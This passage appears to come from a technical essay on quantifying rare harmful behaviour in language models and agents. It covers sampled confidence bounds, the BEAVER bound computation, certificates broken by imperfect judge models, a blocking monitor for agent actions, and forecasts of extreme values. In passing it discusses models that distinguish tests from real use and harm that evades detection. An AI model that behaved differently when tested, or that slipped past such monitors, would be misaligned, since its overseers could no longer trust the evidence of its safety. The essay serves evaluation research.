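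As the name implies, the largest omission is crashes for which the car is not responsible. A car that obeys every rule can still crash when a lorry runs into it from behind or a driver cuts into the 103-metre gap and brakes. A proof that a car never causes a collision therefore doesn't establish that its passengers are safer than they would be with a human driver. Every death would count in Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, whoever was to blame.

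## Language models and AI agents: sampled bounds and computed bounds

A language model calculates a probability for every piece of text it might write next. Testers with access to those probabilities can sometimes compute the chance of a harmful answer without sampling, whereas car testers can only estimate the chance of a crash. But each computation covers only one question, and users will ask millions of questions that no tester has seen.

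### Prompts first, then answers

Both the prompt a model receives and the answer it gives can vary by chance. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Let p(x) be the probability that the answer to prompt x violates the specification. If a test finds no violations, what that shows about p(x) depends on whether the tester sampled prompts, answers or both at random.

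| What the tester does | Result | What it supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asks one prompt 2,995 times | No harmful answer | p(x) is at most 10^-3 for that prompt |
| Asks 2,995 random prompts once each | No harmful answer | The average of p(x) over the set of prompts is at most 10^-3 |
| Computes p(x) for 299 random prompts | p(x) is never above 0.1 | p(x) is above 0.1 for at most 1% of the set |

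A tester can easily mistake repeated answers to the same prompt for independent samples. Suppose the tester asks 300 random prompts ten times each and counts 3,000 independent answers. If one prompt in 200 always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do, the true rate of harmful answers is 0.005, but a sample of 300 prompts will miss all of the bad ones 22% of the time. In those cases the tester would report an upper bound of 10^-3, a fifth of the true rate.

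Total harm depends on the number of uses as well as the average probability of harm. At 100 million answers a day, an average probability of 10^-6 means about a hundred harmful answers daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, at this scale, behaviour unseen during development is likely to become prominent after release. As with the DNA synthesiser, attackers will look for the prompt with the highest p(x).

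*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that test results cannot distinguish between two hypotheses about a model that predict the same behaviour in tests. So if a model can tell tests from real use, none of these bounds carries over to real use.

### Computing the chance of a bad answer

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, December 2025, since revised) describes a program that computes bounds on p(x) that are certain to hold. The program needs the model's token probabilities and a fixed rule for judging each complete answer.

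In Wadhwa and colleagues' toy example, a user asks for a command that lists all files. The rule forbids any answer containing "rm" (delete), "chmod" (change permissions) or the location of the password file. One forward pass, meaning one run of the model, gives a probability of 0.60 that the answer starts with "ls", 0.15 for "echo", 0.12 for "rm", 0.05 each for "chmod" and "cat", and 0.03 that the answer is empty. They call these six beginnings the frontier, the unexplored edge of a tree of possible answers.

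The program always takes the most likely item on the edge. If the item is unfinished, the program runs another forward pass to find how it might continue. "ls" stops there with probability 0.18 and continues with "-la" with probability 0.36. If the item is a complete answer, the program applies the rule, which takes no forward pass. The program stops when no item left on the edge has a probability above a chosen tolerance, here 0.08.

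That happens after eight forward passes. Answers with a total probability of 0.58 have satisfied the rule, and one with a probability of 0.09, which deletes the home directory, has broken it. The other 0.33 is unresolved, so the chance of a forbidden answer is between 0.09 and 0.42. If the program had also counted an answer as forbidden as soon as it began with "rm" or "chmod", the lower limit would have risen to 0.17 and the program would have needed three fewer passes.

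Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of search reaches a given tolerance in fewer forward passes. They tested the program on five models with published weights, from 4 to 70 billion parameters. In the three tasks, a violation meant revealing any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron email archive, completing a C or C++ file with code that a security scanner flags, or continuing a sentence in a way that a classifier scores as toxic. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined a request with instructions designed to provoke a violation. The table counts a prompt as risky if p(x) is certainly above 0.1, safe if it is certainly at most 0.1, and open otherwise.

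| Model | Email addresses: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

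Searching took about two minutes per prompt on the code and toxicity tasks. With 32 searches running at once, all 300 prompts of a task took less than 25 minutes.

### What the sampling comparison shows

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a "sampling verifier", which draws complete answers at random, checks each new one against the rule and adds its exact probability to the total for answers that pass or the total for answers that fail. BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on the toxicity task and 1.2 times as many on the code task, with fewer forward passes. On the email task the two methods gave nearly the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many forward passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

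The sampling verifier's bounds are also certain, because it uses random sampling only to find answers. The comparison therefore doesn't test sampled confidence bounds, which are often better at showing that a prompt is safe. By the zero-failure rule, 29 sampled answers, all harmless, give 95% confidence that p(x) is at most 0.1. At 32 tokens each, the maximum in the code and toxicity tasks, they take 928 forward passes, well within BEAVER's budget of 2,500.

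The difference is greatest when a model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose a model always refuses a request, using 10,000 wordings that each have a probability of 0.0001. That is below the tolerance of 0.001 in these two tasks, so the search would stop before judging any answer and report only that p(x) is between 0 and 1. With sampling, 29 refusals would be enough for the 0.1 limit. Wadhwa and colleagues had this problem with a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 301 cases the model decided in its reasoning to refuse a toxic request, but the program could certify the answer that followed as safe in only one of them.

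Long answers have the same effect. Even if a model gave its preferred token a probability of 99% at every step, its most likely 1,000-token answer would have a probability of only 0.00004. A search with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop extending that answer after about 690 tokens. Lowering the tolerance narrows the gap between the two limits slowly. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, each tenfold reduction required more than five times as many forward passes and narrowed the average gap by less than 40%, from 0.393 to 0.247 and then to 0.153. At that pace, reaching a gap of one in a million would take about 25 more tenfold reductions.

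The program also drops very unlikely tokens to save time and counts their probability as unresolved. This dropped probability averaged about 2% on the code and toxicity tasks, so with these settings the average upper limit on p(x) cannot fall below about 2%, however long the search runs. Limits of 10% or 2% are useful for finding dangerous prompts but far above the 10^-6 that a certificate for a widely used system might need.

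A computed limit has no error rate, and anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation without trusting the developer to have reported every test campaign. Calling the limit "certain" is still a slight overstatement, because the computed probabilities vary a little from run to run. Wadhwa and colleagues mention this as one reason some of their counts differed by up to two prompts when they repeated the search with a larger budget.

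### The confidence interval that remains

Each computed limit covers one prompt. To estimate the share of risky prompts in a whole set, Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random and put a Clopper-Pearson interval around the share that the program found risky. For Qwen3-4B on the toxicity task, that share was 54 in 300, or 18%, with a 95% interval from 13.8% to 22.8%.

Only the lower end of the interval bounds the share of prompts that are truly risky, because the program counts open prompts as not risky. If all 104 open prompts were risky, the share would be 158 in 300, and the upper end of the interval would be about 58%. A developer who wants to claim that the model is safe has to use the 58% figure.

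The statistical step was also avoidable. The email set contains 10,000 combinations of request and instructions, and at the reported speed of 0.4 seconds per prompt, checking all of them would take a little over an hour. The other two sets have 4,096 and 5,000 combinations and would take five to six hours each, because each prompt takes longer to check. Sampling is necessary for the prompts that real users send, because nobody can list them all.

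### When the judge is part of the problem

All of these limits depend on the rule that judges the answers. People cannot read every answer, so developers often use a second language model as the judge. Its mistakes can undermine a certificate, and collecting more data does not reveal the problem.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) shows how such a certificate is supposed to work. The method uses one part of its data to choose a candidate model and the other to compute an upper limit on unsafe behaviour that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the data cannot support the safety constraint, the method returns "No Solution Found". The limit must be computed on separate data because the method chose the candidate for its good results on the first part, and those results may overstate its safety.

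*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, an ICLR 2026 paper, analyses a broad family of these methods and identifies a way they fail. Proxy data, such as inferred feedback or the verdicts of learned judges, can introduce dependencies that the certificate assumes are absent, so a system may look certified while still violating its constraints. A related ICLR paper, *Towards Statistical Verification of Fairness in Agentic Alignment*, traces the problem to the gap between proxy feedback and the truth, a gap that is common when one AI system is trained on another's feedback.

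Suppose a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time. A judge recognises nine tenths of these, or 1.8% of all answers, and misses the other 0.2%. The developer trains the model against the judge until the model stops giving the answers that the judge recognises. The model still gives harmful answers 0.2% of the time, and the judge flags none of them. After 2,995 answers without a flag, the developer reports with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of answers are harmful. Correcting for the judge's earlier miss rate of 10% raises this limit only to 0.11%. The true rate is 0.2%, so the limit is wrong in every test campaign, although 95% confidence should mean it is wrong in at most one in twenty.

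Both ICLR papers derive sufficient conditions under which certificates become valid again. In the example, the developer could freeze the model, draw fresh prompts and have people label the answers. A sample of 2,995 answers would include at least one harmful one 99.75% of the time. But the developer used a judge to avoid that labeling. Measuring the judge's new miss rate would take even more labels, because people would have to read about 25,000 of the trained model's answers to find 50 harmful ones.

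*Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a method for certifying models with imperfect judges. It acknowledges that its certificates hold relative to the human-labelled data used for calibration and inherit any bias in those labels. It also cautions against relying too heavily on statistical certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

### Agents and errors that occur together

An AI agent can open files, run programs and send messages, so harm may require several things to go wrong in the same task. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that computes an upper limit on the probability that the agent's next action breaks a security policy, and blocks the action if the limit is too high.

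In their example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, sensitive data from file A survives with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of a leak is

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

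But the tool could fail only when file A is sensitive, which raises the chance of both happening from 0.09 to 0.1. These failures could also happen only when file B is harmless, so that the two risks never overlap. The chance of a leak is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, the highest value consistent with the three probabilities. A company that blocks every transfer with a leak risk of 30% or more would allow this one if it assumed independence.

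Here the two answers are close. The gap depends on whether one failure is enough to cause harm or several have to coincide.

| Situation | Risk if failures are independent | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ten transfers, each with a 1% chance of a leak; one leak is enough | 9.6% | 10% |
| Three safety checks, each missing 10% of attacks; all must miss | 0.1% | 10% |

Assuming independence is therefore most harmful when safeguards are stacked, as the experiments with several versions of one program also showed. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe an agent that runs the same removal tool twice on one file. If the runs were independent, the probability that both fail would be the square of the probability that one fails, but a tool that misses a phone number the first time will miss it again.

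Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of events, and 30 yes-or-no facts already have about a billion. The monitor tracks only single events and pairs, so its limit can be higher than the exact worst case but never lower. On recorded command-line tasks, it blocked every action that the exact calculation would have blocked, taking about a fifth of a second on average. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of those actions. A version set to treat the files' risks as strongly correlated blocked too many actions, and at the strictest threshold 39% of those it blocked were acceptable. The probabilities in these tasks were randomly generated, so the results show how closely the monitor follows the exact worst case, not how often real agents leak data.

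The limit from Solko-Breslin and colleagues is sound, as they say, given the probabilities that go into it. They suggest bounding a tool's failure rate by running trials and computing a Clopper-Pearson limit, which has some chance of being wrong. If an agent uses ten tools and each has a limit at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one limit is wrong can be as high as 50%. Raising each limit to 99.5% confidence lowers that maximum to 5% and takes 1.8 times as many failure-free trials. They also assume that no attacker can provoke failures.

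Long tasks are harder to bound because, without information about correlations, the bound on total risk can approach 1 even if the risk at each step is tiny. If the 100-step agent ran for 10,000 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, the risks would sum to 1, which is an uninformative bound. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one harm would be about 63%. Agents also write scripts as they work, and nobody can describe in advance how each script will handle sensitive data, which adds model error.

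### Forecasting what testing has not reached

Developers who cannot test as many prompts as users will send can try to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues start with the elicitation probability of each test query. This is again p(x), the chance that a response to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. They then forecast the highest p(x) among a much larger number of queries.

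Their main method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. It assumes that the highest p(x) among n queries follows

−ln p_max(n) = c · n^(−a),

where c and a are constants. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest values in the test and then extend.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a p(x) of one in a million, so that −ln p is 13.8, and the fitted a is 0.1. For a million queries, which is a thousand times as many, the forecast divides 13.8 by 1000^0.1, or about 2, giving a −ln p of 6.9. The worst of the million queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 1,000 attempts.

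Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test, because they use only ten values. With ten values, the standard error of a slope like this one is about a third of the slope. With a at 0.067 the forecast in the example becomes 1 in 6,100, and with a at 0.133 it becomes 1 in 245. The method also needs real queries to come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the tail to keep its shape beyond the data. Butler and Finelli's straight line for software bugs relied on a similar assumption. A query that triggers a hidden behaviour would not lie on the line. The forecast is therefore useful for deciding what to investigate, but it does not have the guaranteed error rate of a sampled confidence bound.

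Several 2026 papers estimate rare probabilities more directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* contrasts its precise estimates for single rare events with the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* builds an unsafe model to help estimate how often a safe one gives harmful answers to a fixed prompt.

Importance sampling lets a tester use an unsafe model to estimate, with fewer samples, how often a safe model gives harmful answers. Suppose harmful answers have a probability of one in a million in the safe model and one in ten in the unsafe one, and each harmful answer is 100,000 times more likely in the unsafe model. A tester who draws 1,000 answers from the unsafe model will see about 100 harmful ones. Weighting each by 1/100,000 gives the safe model's rate to within about 10%, while ten million answers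 from the safe model would contain only about ten harmful ones. However, the tester will probably miss any kind of harmful answer that the safe model gives and the unsafe one rarely does. The paper also acknowledges that its judge can be wrong and that a capable misaligned system might produce harm that escapes detection.

### How far this is from assurance

In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out the AI safety research priorities that more than 100 people from 11 countries identified at a meeting in Singapore in April 2025. Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark contributed. They define verification to include both qualitative and quantitative justifications, so a sampled confidence bound could qualify. But they call quantitative risk assessment for AI systems "an important open area of research", needed to reduce uncertainty and the large safety margins that come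 with it, and they accept that current science does not fully cover all risks.

That assessment still holds for the most capable systems. In September 2026, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* reported that direct evaluation cannot precisely estimate how often severe, rare behaviours occur. This includes OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which estimates how common a behaviour is under realistic prompts but becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough. Wadhwa and colleagues are more optimistic and conclude that developers can characterise a model's safety "soundly and tractably" before release. Their evidence comes from answers of at most 32 tokens, and a prompt they call safe may still produce a violation one time in ten.
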